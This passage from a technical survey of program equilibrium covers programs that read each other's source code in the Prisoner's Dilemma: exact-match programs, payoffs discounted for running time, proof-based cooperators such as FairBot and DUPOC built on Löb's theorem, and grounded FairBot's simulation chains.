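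*Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* simulated this kind of game and found the same difference. The machines defected frequently at first, but selection led the population to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when machines were penalized for their size, but survived when they were penalized for changing state often. One likely reason is that two tit-for-tat machines can cooperate without ever changing state, while a machine that counts rounds has to change state every round.

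A one-shot game has no rounds to count, so charging for computation deters exploitation there only when exploiters must do other work, such as the reciprocal cooperator's second test.

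## Matching source code when running time is discounted

The exact-match program only compares its opponent's source code with its own, which takes about as little computation as any check one program can run on another. Moshe Tennenholtz based his program equilibria on this program in 2004. In 2008, Lance Fortnow set no limit on how long programs could run, but reduced a player's payoff with each step that player's program took.

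### An equilibrium of identical texts

Tennenholtz has the players write in a small language without loops. A program can store a value, compare two items, branch on the result and choose an action. It never returns to an earlier line, so it always stops. The names P1 and P2 stand for the two programs as files, and both players submit this:

IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1).

The numbers after DO are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting. If one player submits any other program, even one that always cooperates, the texts differ and the other player's program defects.

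J. V. Howard (1988) described a self-recognizing program of the same kind in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, before the idea had its name, and noted that R. P. McAfee had reached the result independently in an unpublished 1984 article. (This is not the Nigel Howard who studied visible rules.) Tennenholtz's language gives each program access to its own text, but Howard shows that a program can recognize copies of itself without that access. The first half of his algorithm is a set of instructions, and the second half is a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. To test another algorithm, it checks that the other's first half matches the quoted text and that the other's second half is the same text in quotation marks. His BASIC version takes 37 lines.

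Tennenholtz then extends the result to any finite game with any number of players. The program contains an agreed strategy for each player and, for each player who might deviate, the strategies the others can use to hold that player's payoff as low as possible. If all the texts match, everyone follows the agreement. If one differs, the others punish the player who submitted it. Any agreement that gives each player at least their punishment payoff is therefore an equilibrium. This is a folk theorem like those for repeated games, except that the punishment comes in the same round as the deviation.

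The theorem applies to unfair agreements as well as fair ones. Under the standard payoffs, two players could both submit a program that has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Player 1 has no better reply, because any other program would get at most 1.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the idea from programs to any devices that respond to each other, such as lawyers or price-matching advertisements, and also lets players decline to commit.

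### A payoff that shrinks with every step

The ban on loops rules out most real software, including any program that predicts its opponent by running it. Fortnow lifts the ban and lets players submit any Turing machine, even one that never stops. To discourage endless computation, he discounts payoffs as running time grows. He had tried out the idea in a 2008 blog post, *Discounted Time*, where he objected to hard time limits. Under a one-hour limit, an answer that takes 61 minutes counts as a failure, although hardly anyone would find it much less satisfying than one that takes 60.

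Fortnow multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, as before, where t counts only the steps of that player's own program. Two more rules cover programs that never choose an action:

- If only one program chooses an action, its author gets the best payoff that the action could have brought, multiplied by δᵗ. The other player gets zero.
- If neither program chooses an action, both players get zero.

Discounting takes little away from the payoff of exact matching. With δ at 1 − 10⁻¹², a text comparison that takes 10,000 steps lowers the payoff by about one part in 100 million. Cooperation beats immediate defection as long as 3δᵗ is above 1, so the break-even point is ln 3 / (−ln δ), as before, or about 1.1 trillion steps.

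The figure depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nothing in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it would make mutual cooperation worth 13 and mutual defection 11, and the break-even point would fall to about 170 billion steps. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) point out in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* that negative payoffs would give players a reason to delay, because discounting makes a loss smaller.

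### Match, or simulate and punish

Fortnow's equilibrium program first checks whether the other program is the expected one. If it is, the program plays its part in the agreement. If not, it runs the other program to see which action it chooses and picks the reply that gives the other player the lowest payoff.

Under the standard payoffs, a deviator whose program halts gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A deviator whose program loops forever gets 0. The loop also keeps the equilibrium program simulating forever, so that program's author gets 0, but this doesn't help the deviator.

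A player who defects gets 5 if the opponent's program never halts, but a deviator can't exploit this rule by halting while the equilibrium program runs forever. The equilibrium program only runs a copy of her program, so the copy halts when hers does. Fortnow doesn't let programs randomize, so the copy also chooses the same action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the simulation is unnecessary, because defecting is the harshest reply to either action. A plain exact-match program does better than one that simulates when the opponent loops forever, because it defects at once and gets a payoff of 5.

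Simulation helps in games where the harshest reply depends on what the deviator does. Suppose the winner of matching pennies gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A punisher in Tennenholtz's model can do no better than toss a fair coin, which leaves the deviator with an average of one half. Fortnow's program simulates the deviator to find out which side it has chosen, and so always wins. It can therefore enforce an agreement that gives one player a 90 per cent chance of winning, which Tennenholtz's programs can't.

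An agreement like this also requires the two programs to coordinate on a random outcome. Kalai and colleagues show why this is useful with a game in which each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. The players could average 5 each by letting a coin toss decide which of them fights. If they randomized separately with the same probability of fighting, they could average no more than 3.125 each.

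Fortnow's programs produce a joint coin toss with an operation called exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ:

1. Before submitting a program, each player tosses a coin and writes the result into the program as a 0 or a 1.
2. Each program checks that the other is the expected one, apart from that bit.
3. Each program combines the two bits with XOR. If the result is 0, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If it is 1, they do the reverse.

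A player who skips the toss and always writes 1 gains nothing, because the other player's toss still makes the two results equally likely. A program that read the other's bit before choosing its own would fail the check, and its author would get at most 2. The player who loses the toss gets 0 and would rather fight and get 2, but can no longer change programs. Longer strings of bits allow other probabilities.

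With this method, Fortnow proves a folk theorem for agreements that use a joint random draw. If each player can do better than the punishment payoff, then for δ close enough to 1, some equilibrium has payoffs as close as desired to the agreement's.

### A player with nothing to gain

The condition that each player can do better than the punishment payoff is essential. Fortnow shows this with the following game, in which the row player's payoff again comes first:

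| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players agree to toss a joint coin to decide whether to play Up and Left or Down and Right. Row's average payoff is 1 and Column's is 3. If computation were free, this could be an equilibrium, because Row's program could punish any deviation by playing Down, which gives Column a payoff of 1.

But Row can get 1 by playing Up, whatever Column does, and can never get more. Reading Column's program only lowers Row's payoff, so Row does better with a program that plays Up at once. Column then faces no punishment and prefers Left, which gives 5 against Up instead of 4. The agreement breaks down even if running time is discounted only slightly. In this case Column is better off without the agreement, and Row still gets 1.

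The same problem affects a Prisoner's Dilemma agreement that gives one player exactly 1, the payoff from mutual defection. That player has no reason to spend any time checking. A slightly higher payoff solves the problem. With δ at 1 − 10⁻¹², a player who expects 1.001 can run for about a billion steps before discounting reduces its payoff to 1.

Discounting can also create an equilibrium where there was none. In the largest-integer game, two players each name a whole number. The player who names the larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a large enough number. Fortnow says the game has none in Tennenholtz's model either.

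When running time is discounted, both players can submit a program that outputs 1 if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise runs the other program and outputs a number one higher. If both do this, they split the prize and get almost 50 each. A player who submits a different program gets nothing, because her program either halts and loses or never halts.

Reading the other program makes a large difference to the players' payoffs. Fortnow and Santhanam study the same game with discounting but without access to source code. In their version, both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their equilibrium payoffs approach zero as the discount for running time shrinks.

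### Why cheaper programs can't take over

Costly inspection failed earlier because an unconditional cooperator could avoid the fee and still get 3 from conditional cooperators. An exact-match program prevents this free-riding by cooperating only with copies of itself. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 against it, and even a faster version of the program gets at most 1, because its text is different.

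Replacing discounting with a fixed fee c for each comparison allows a comparison with the earlier populations. In a population of exact-match programs, everyone gets 3 − c. An unconditional cooperator entering this population would get 0, a defector 1 and a conditional cooperator 1 − c. The population is therefore stable at any fee below 2, whereas the mixture with conditional cooperators disappeared at a fee of two thirds. An exact-match program needs only one comparison because a copy of itself is certain to check, whereas Danielson's reciprocal cooperator needed a second test to determine whether its partner was checking.

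Exact-match programs can also do well in a population that includes defectors. Howard imagines a tournament between five defectors and five self-recognizing programs. Under the standard payoffs, each self-recognizing program gets 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, or 17 in total. Each defector gets 9. The self-recognizing programs score higher as long as the fee is below about 0.89 per meeting.

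The same feature keeps wasteful code in place. Suppose both players submit a program that counts to a billion before it compares the texts. Counting lowers each player's payoff by about 0.1 per cent, but neither can remove it alone, because the shorter program would no longer match. The useless code therefore stays until both players switch to a new text. In Rubinstein's repeated games, by contrast, a tiny penalty for memory was enough to make players drop threats they never used.

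### Brittleness

Exact matching is brittle. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to a self-recognizing program creates a new type, so a population can split into groups that defect against each other over minute differences. He observes that such splits are "scarcely unknown in the real world".

Suppose there are ten equally good versions of the program and each player picks one at random. The texts match one time in ten, so each player averages 1.2 instead of 3. A comparison fee of 0.2 would cancel the gain over mutual defection. Exact matching is therefore of little use unless the players can agree on a text beforehand.

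An obvious remedy is to compare what the programs do instead of their source code. Ideally, a program would cooperate with any program that behaved exactly as it did in every encounter. It would then accept a faster version of itself and still reject an unconditional cooperator, which behaves differently toward defectors. But van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

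One approach restricts players to decision trees whose branches can depend on what the other players do, so two players can cooperate without submitting identical texts. But deciding whether a set of these strategies has any consistent outcome is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it.

Howard suggests the simpler compromise of comparing only the subroutine each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rest of the two programs could then differ, but the players would still have to agree on the subroutine. Each program would also have to make sure the other really used it.

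Programs that search for proofs or run simulations don't need identical source code to cooperate. But a program that checks only whether its opponent will cooperate will accept an unconditional cooperator, which can again skip inspection and free-ride on programs that do inspect. Exact matching resists such free-riders because it rejects any program whose text differs, but this also makes it brittle.

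In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) use numbers instead of program text. Each player chooses a number, and its probability of cooperating rises with that number plus γ times the other player's, so small differences between players have small effects. Under the standard payoffs, players who start near even odds of cooperating and adjust their numbers selfishly move toward cooperation if γ is above 3/7. But γ is fixed in this basic version, so a player can't choose to ignore the other's number. When the strength of the response was instead learned, starting from zero, the players didn't reliably arrive at cooperation.

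### When one player has the faster computer

The analysis so far assumes that both players lose the same fraction of their payoff per step. Howard also imagines "superior" programs on fast computers that can always work out what "inferior" programs on slow ones will do. A superior program can copy the action it predicts. An inferior program that recognizes this policy should cooperate, because it gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In a population where the inferior programs also cooperate with their own copies but not with other inferior types, the superior programs do best, because every program cooperates with them.

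The slower player can't use the same method. Fortnow and Santhanam describe two equally patient players, one whose computer performs a million operations a second and one whose computer performs a trillion. The slower player loses about 10⁻⁶ of the payoff per step and the faster one about 10⁻¹². If the faster player's program runs for a billion steps, that player loses 0.1 per cent of the payoff, but the slower player would lose almost all of its payoff by simulating the program. Both players would still lose little by comparing the two texts.

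Their factoring game shows how such a difference can decide who wins. Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. The players don't read each other's programs, but Bob sees Alice's number before he starts. If running time didn't reduce payoffs, Bob would always win, since he could try every possible factor. In practice, much of cryptography relies on factoring being hard.

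Let Alice lose a fraction ε of her payoff per step and Bob lose εᶜ, where c is greater than 1. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and c = 2, they have the two computers just described. Alice can write down a random number with tens of thousands of binary digits and lose little of her payoff. Bob can get 1 by giving up at once, so trying to factor the number is worthwhile only if he can finish within about 690 billion steps. The outcome depends on whether he can factor a number that long within that limit.

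Fortnow and Santhanam analyze what happens as each step of computation reduces both players' payoffs by less, while c stays the same. Roughly, Bob wins in every equilibrium if factoring a typical n-digit number takes fewer than nᶜ steps. If it takes more, there is an equilibrium in which Alice names a long random number and Bob gives up immediately. For example, if the best method took n³ steps, Alice could win when c was 2, but Bob would win when c was 4. If no method runs in polynomial time (within some fixed power of n), Alice can win however large c is.

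Even when factoring is hard, Bob wins in another equilibrium. His program would factor any number by brute force, however long that took, so Alice can't win and may as well name an easy number. Bob then never has to carry out the long search. Fortnow and Santhanam think Alice would avoid this equilibrium, since she moves first and can choose a number that suits her. If she named a huge number, Bob would do better to give up than to run his program.

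Bob could also save time by using a bigger program. If he stored every number that Alice might name, along with its factors, he could look up the answer almost as quickly as he could read the question. Discounting reduces his payoff for running time but not for the size of the table, so he would win even if factoring were hard. But for numbers of up to a million binary digits, the table could need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. Fortnow and Santhanam regard programs of this size as infeasible. With a suitable limit on program size, Alice can win again, unless fairly small circuits can factor a substantial share of large numbers.

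## Searching for proofs of cooperation with a limited budget

A program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate avoids the brittleness of exact matching. But when two such programs meet, each has to prove that the other, which is also searching for a proof, will cooperate.

### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, but it can also prove things about programs, because numbers can encode source code and proofs. As long as everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

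When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each program will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Each proof seems to depend on the other, so most people expect both searches to fail. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95 per cent predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

In fact the two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for the statement "there is a proof of X in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic proves

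□X → X,

then it also proves X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof of X. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Finding that proof makes each FairBot cooperate, so X is true.
3. These two steps rely only on the programs' source code, so Peano Arithmetic can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □X → X.
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves X.
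5. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

The surprising part of step 4 comes from Löb's theorem, whose proof starts from a sentence that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of this sentence, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose this sentence has a proof. Checking that proof establishes the "if" part, so the sentence yields a proof that both FairBots cooperate. As before, that proof would make them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. That is the sentence itself, so this reasoning proves it, and both FairBots do cooperate. Neither program has to run the other, so there is no endless regress.

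Two FairBots can cooperate without using the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

### PrudentBot's second test

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, defects and gets the 5. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, while FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both. PrudentBot is therefore a proof-based version of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

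Barasz and colleagues show that such a program needs the second test. Suppose a program considers only what it can prove about how its opponent acts toward it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. An unconditional cooperator provably cooperates too, so the program can't tell the two apart and must treat them alike.

The second test also needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in Peano Arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom. If it ran both searches in Peano Arithmetic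 alone, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks they should infect their friends to return the virus's cooperation. The example works for viruses, but Gauthier's objection to Danielson's program was about exploiting innocent people.

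### What the budget limits

An unlimited search that finds nothing never ends, so no computer could run FairBot as described. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; journal version 2019) gives the program a proof budget of k characters, which limits the length of a proof but not the time spent looking for it. If the program finds no proof within that budget that its opponent will cooperate, it defects. Critch and colleagues later named it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

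Write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be the statement that two DUPOCs with budget k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate. The proof system can establish this for every k:

□ₖp(k) → p(k).

According to the bounded version of Löb's theorem, there is then some threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k̂. The proof system must meet four conditions:

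- It can describe any computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof doesn't have to repeat a long expression.
- It can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. For practical proof systems, Critch expects the verification to be at most a fixed multiple of the original proof's length.

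A large enough budget k works because one general proof covers every k above the threshold. If the general proof has N characters, the proof for a particular k takes about 2N characters, plus a constant, plus the digits of k. Doubling k adds one binary digit to this second proof but doubles the number of characters allowed, so the proof eventually fits within the budget.

If k is too small for any useful proof, both DUPOCs defect and get 1 each. They also both defect if only one has a large budget, because the one whose budget is too small defects, so the other can't prove that its opponent will cooperate.

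Nobody has calculated the threshold for a realistic proof system. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and finding the lowest k at which they cooperate. A related question is how quickly the threshold grows as the programs get longer.

Critch also proves, more generally, that two programs with different code and budgets cooperate once both budgets are large enough, provided they meet two conditions. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each must get an extra allowance for reading a long opponent. If verifying a proof takes a fixed multiple of its length, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's length is enough.

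### Surprises

Critch and colleagues compare DUPOC, which no opponent can exploit, with CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent. With large budgets, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more cooperative than DUPOC. A proof that both CUPODs defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

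Small budgets reverse the results. If neither kind of program can find a proof, two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. More computation therefore helps a pair of DUPOCs and harms a pair of CUPODs, even though searching is free for both.

Another program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two of these programs also cooperate when their budgets are large, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Critch and colleagues also consider programs that choose partly at random. One version cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When q is 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time.

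They think institutions could use the same logic. Two organizations that have inspected each other's rules could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each has a rule to cooperate once it knows the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling, so the organizations need no contract or penalty.

### A concrete proof system

Duclaux and colleagues specify their proof system in full, which Critch and colleagues did not, and they check their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their system, S, is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an added axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

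The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. About 96,000 of the total support a single result about how efficiently S can verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verification takes a fixed multiple of a proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because, in the argument, S only has to verify proofs that are very short compared with k.

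They also settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same budget. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the two actions turns one program into the other, which suggests that they should act in opposite ways. But the swap didn't extend to the proof checker, where a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection. In S this can't happen:

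1. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. DUPOC's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does.
3. If both succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
4. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, so both must fail.

At every budget, DUPOC defects against CUPOD, but CUPOD never finds a proof that it will, so CUPOD cooperates. Under the standard payoffs, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

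Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from Critch and colleagues, a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues thought DIMCID would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough budget it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore be enough to make it defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does.

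### Proving that a search fails

Some outcomes remain open because one program has to prove that another's search will fail, and such a proof can be longer than the search's budget. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it will defect. It can't find one, since it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects, but no proof within its budget shows that it will.

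For an ordinary search with budget k, it is enough to prove that no proof of up to k symbols leads to a contradiction. S can always prove this by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the resulting proof may be enormous. Nobody knows whether there is one of about k symbols. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve main programs, 69 have definite outcomes, and the other nine depend on whether such a short proof exists.

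Bounded PrudentBot has the same problem. Critch and colleagues had asked whether such a program could exist, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one that exploits unconditional cooperators as intended. But it is still unknown whether the proofs it needs to cooperate with DUPOC, or with a copy of itself, fit within its budget. If they do, it cooperates in both pairings. Otherwise, both programs defect in each pairing. The unlimited PrudentBot could use stronger axioms for its second test, but the bounded version can only use a larger budget, and it might need a far larger one.

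### How much the programs must reveal

In all these results, each program reads its opponent's entire source code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that know less. They say players have undetectable deviations if they can always change how their programs act without the opponent noticing. We saw earlier that the ordinary game's equilibria return in this case. To prove it, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. If one player switches to a defector that the opponent's program can't distinguish from the original, the opponent's program still cooperates and the player gets 5 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium.

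For this to happen, every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one that cooperates and one that defects. If every program looks different, as when players can read all the code, undetectable deviations are impossible.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, so Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with partial information. They used eight programs: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that test how their opponent behaves against other programs. The payoffs were 3 for exploiting an opponent, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited, with no deduction for searching.

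With full information, there were equilibria in which both players always cooperated, others in which both always defected, and one in which both cooperated 11 times in 18. Under the replicator equation, 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures all ended in full cooperation and kept some DUPOCs. Unconditional cooperators also survived in 962 of them.

Each program then received only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if the opponents it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, its level of caution. One version of the experiment made it hard to tell apart programs that behaved alike, and the other made it hard to tell apart programs with similar code.

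The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, from 0 to 1. Picking out one of eight programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 supplies about 1.4 bits. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution (α) | Similar behavior is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
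|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. More cautious programs needed more information, and programs that required certainty needed all the information.

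The sharp thresholds depend partly on the answer to the open question about failed searches. These results assume that the required proofs don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but it also appears and disappears at lower levels. With full information, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, compared with all 1,000 under the original assumption. The results also depend on which programs are included. Adding two that single out either DUPOC or CUPOD for defection lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent.

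### Putting a price on the search

Critch and colleagues suggest that payoffs should reflect the extra searching PrudentBot does, but none of these papers works out what happens when searching reduces an agent's payoff. The rest of this section is a new argument based on the standard payoffs.

When two FairBots with large enough budgets play each other and each search lowers a player's payoff by c, both get 3 − c. A player who switched to an unconditional cooperator would get 3, because the other FairBot would prove that it cooperates and would cooperate too. Two FairBots are therefore not an equilibrium for any c > 0. They are an equilibrium when c = 0, because neither can get more than 3 from the other. Raising the cap on proof length does not restore the equilibrium when c > 0, since the player gains by not searching at all.

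Players again free-ride on inspection, and cooperation unravels as it did in Rubinstein's repeated games, until both players get 1. In the simulations where searching did not reduce payoffs, unconditional cooperators and DUPOCs usually survived together with equal payoffs. If searching had reduced payoffs at all, the unconditional cooperators would have done better than the DUPOCs.

A search can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but a search that fails must go through every candidate. The code in Critch and colleagues' paper tries strings made from 100 different characters. A budget of ten characters is too small to prove even that an unconditional defector defects, but it still allows about 10²⁰ strings. With Fortnow's discount of one part in a trillion per step, checking them all would reduce the payoff to almost nothing.

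Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search is free. If the right proof comes first on the list, two DUPOCs find it almost immediately. But that doesn't shorten the search against a defector. Suppose a successful search costs a and a failed one costs b. In the earlier population of unconditional cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators, the share of defectors at which searching pays for itself becomes

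a/(1 − b + a).

If a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, this is about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if both kinds of search cost 0.05.

When b is above 1, a FairBot that meets a defector ends up with less than 0, which is worse than letting the defector exploit it. It also does worse than an unconditional cooperator against everyone else. No player would choose FairBot, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium among these three programs.

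A program could limit its spending on failed searches by trying a few likely proofs and then giving up, but it would recognize fewer cooperators. This also doesn't stop free-riding, because a program that never searches spends even less.

### A cheap partner for PrudentBot

PrudentBot prevents this kind of free-riding by defecting against unconditional cooperators. Two PrudentBots with budgets large enough to cooperate each need two searches, so if a search costs 0.2, both get 2.6.

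But PrudentBot also cooperates with partners that use less computation, such as a text recognizer that cooperates if its opponent's source code is exactly PrudentBot's and defects otherwise. PrudentBot can easily prove that the recognizer cooperates with it and defects against an unconditional defector. Barasz and colleagues use the same kind of program to show that another agent, JustBot, can be exploited. JustBot cooperates with any program that would cooperate with FairBot, including one that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code and therefore defects against JustBot.

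If comparing two complete texts costs 0.01, a player facing PrudentBot can expect:

| Program | Payoff against PrudentBot |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2.6 |
| FairBot | 2.8 |
| Text recognizer | 2.99 |

Two PrudentBots are therefore not an equilibrium either, because each player would rather submit the recognizer.

If one player submits the recognizer, the other has to keep PrudentBot, because the recognizer defects against any other text and leaves its opponent with at most 1. The player with PrudentBot runs both searches and gets 2.6, while the player with the recognizer runs only a quick comparison and gets 2.99. As in Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but if both submit the recognizer, neither finds PrudentBot's text and both defect.

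Whether this lopsided pair is an equilibrium depends on the fee for reading. It is one if programs pay a flat fee of 0.01 however much they read. The recognizer has to read something, since PrudentBot won't cooperate with a program that treats everyone the same, and reading less wouldn't lower the recognizer's fee.

If every character has a price, the pair isn't stable, because the recognizer's author can switch to a program that checks a single character where PrudentBot differs from the defector used in the second test. PrudentBot can still prove that this partial reader cooperates with it and defects against that defector, so PrudentBot cooperates, and the partial reader's author saves nearly all of the 0.01.

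The other player can now replace PrudentBot with a program that has the same character in the same place but always defects. The partial reader cooperates with it, so this player gets 5 and the partial reader's author gets 0. That author then does better by always defecting, and both players get 1 again. Players who randomize over programs may still cooperate some of the time, but no pair that includes PrudentBot is an equilibrium when searching and reading each character both reduce a player's payoff.

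Exact-match programs avoid this because a player who shortens the comparison also changes the text that the other program checks for. PrudentBot, however, checks only behavior. Barasz and colleagues prove that every program in the family that includes FairBot and PrudentBot acts the same way toward opponents that provably behave alike. A player who faces one of them can therefore switch to whichever program behaves the same way with the least checking. PrudentBot could test its opponents against more kinds of defector, which would force them to read more of its text. But every extra test requires another search, and there are infinitely many ways to write a defector.

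## Programs that simulate each other

Programs can also run each other instead of searching for proofs. Danielson found that two programs that both do this never reach a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having each program occasionally cooperate without running the other.

### A chain that ends

His program, grounded FairBot, has two rules:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
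2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against grounded FairBot and copy its action.

When two grounded FairBots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each program in the chain has the same chance e of stopping it, so the chain exceeds n programs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that action, and the copying continues up to the real program, so both players always cooperate. Counting the real program, each player's chain contains 1/e programs on average.

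Oesterheld compares the first rule to tit for tat's opening cooperation and the second to its copying of the opponent's last move. A defector can exploit tit for tat only in the first round and grounded FairBot only when the first rule applies. He shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, as long as they react only to the opponent's last move.

### Choosing e

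Under the standard payoffs, an unconditional defector gets 5 from grounded FairBot with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4e. This is no better than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if e is at most 1/2.

A program that defects only some of the time can do better than that. Its real action and its simulated action are separate random draws, so it sometimes defects while grounded FairBot cooperates. If it cooperates with probability q, grounded FairBot cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the other program averages

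1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q².

Under the standard payoffs, when e is 1/2, a program that cooperates half the time averages 3.125, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Always cooperating (q = 1) is the best reply only if e is at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. With that payoff, defecting part of the time never does better than both always cooperating and always defecting.

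A smaller e gives more protection against defectors but makes the chain longer:

| e | Average number of programs run | Defector's payoff | Grounded FairBot's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Some chains are much longer than average. When e is 0.01, more than a third contain over 100 programs. This is a problem for partners with a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that simulates its opponent but defects if the simulation takes too long. It can therefore defect against grounded FairBot even though it would otherwise cooperate. One commenter suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, part of which it can pass on to its simulations. But a program that could see its full allowance could detect that it was in the real game, where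 it could safely defect.

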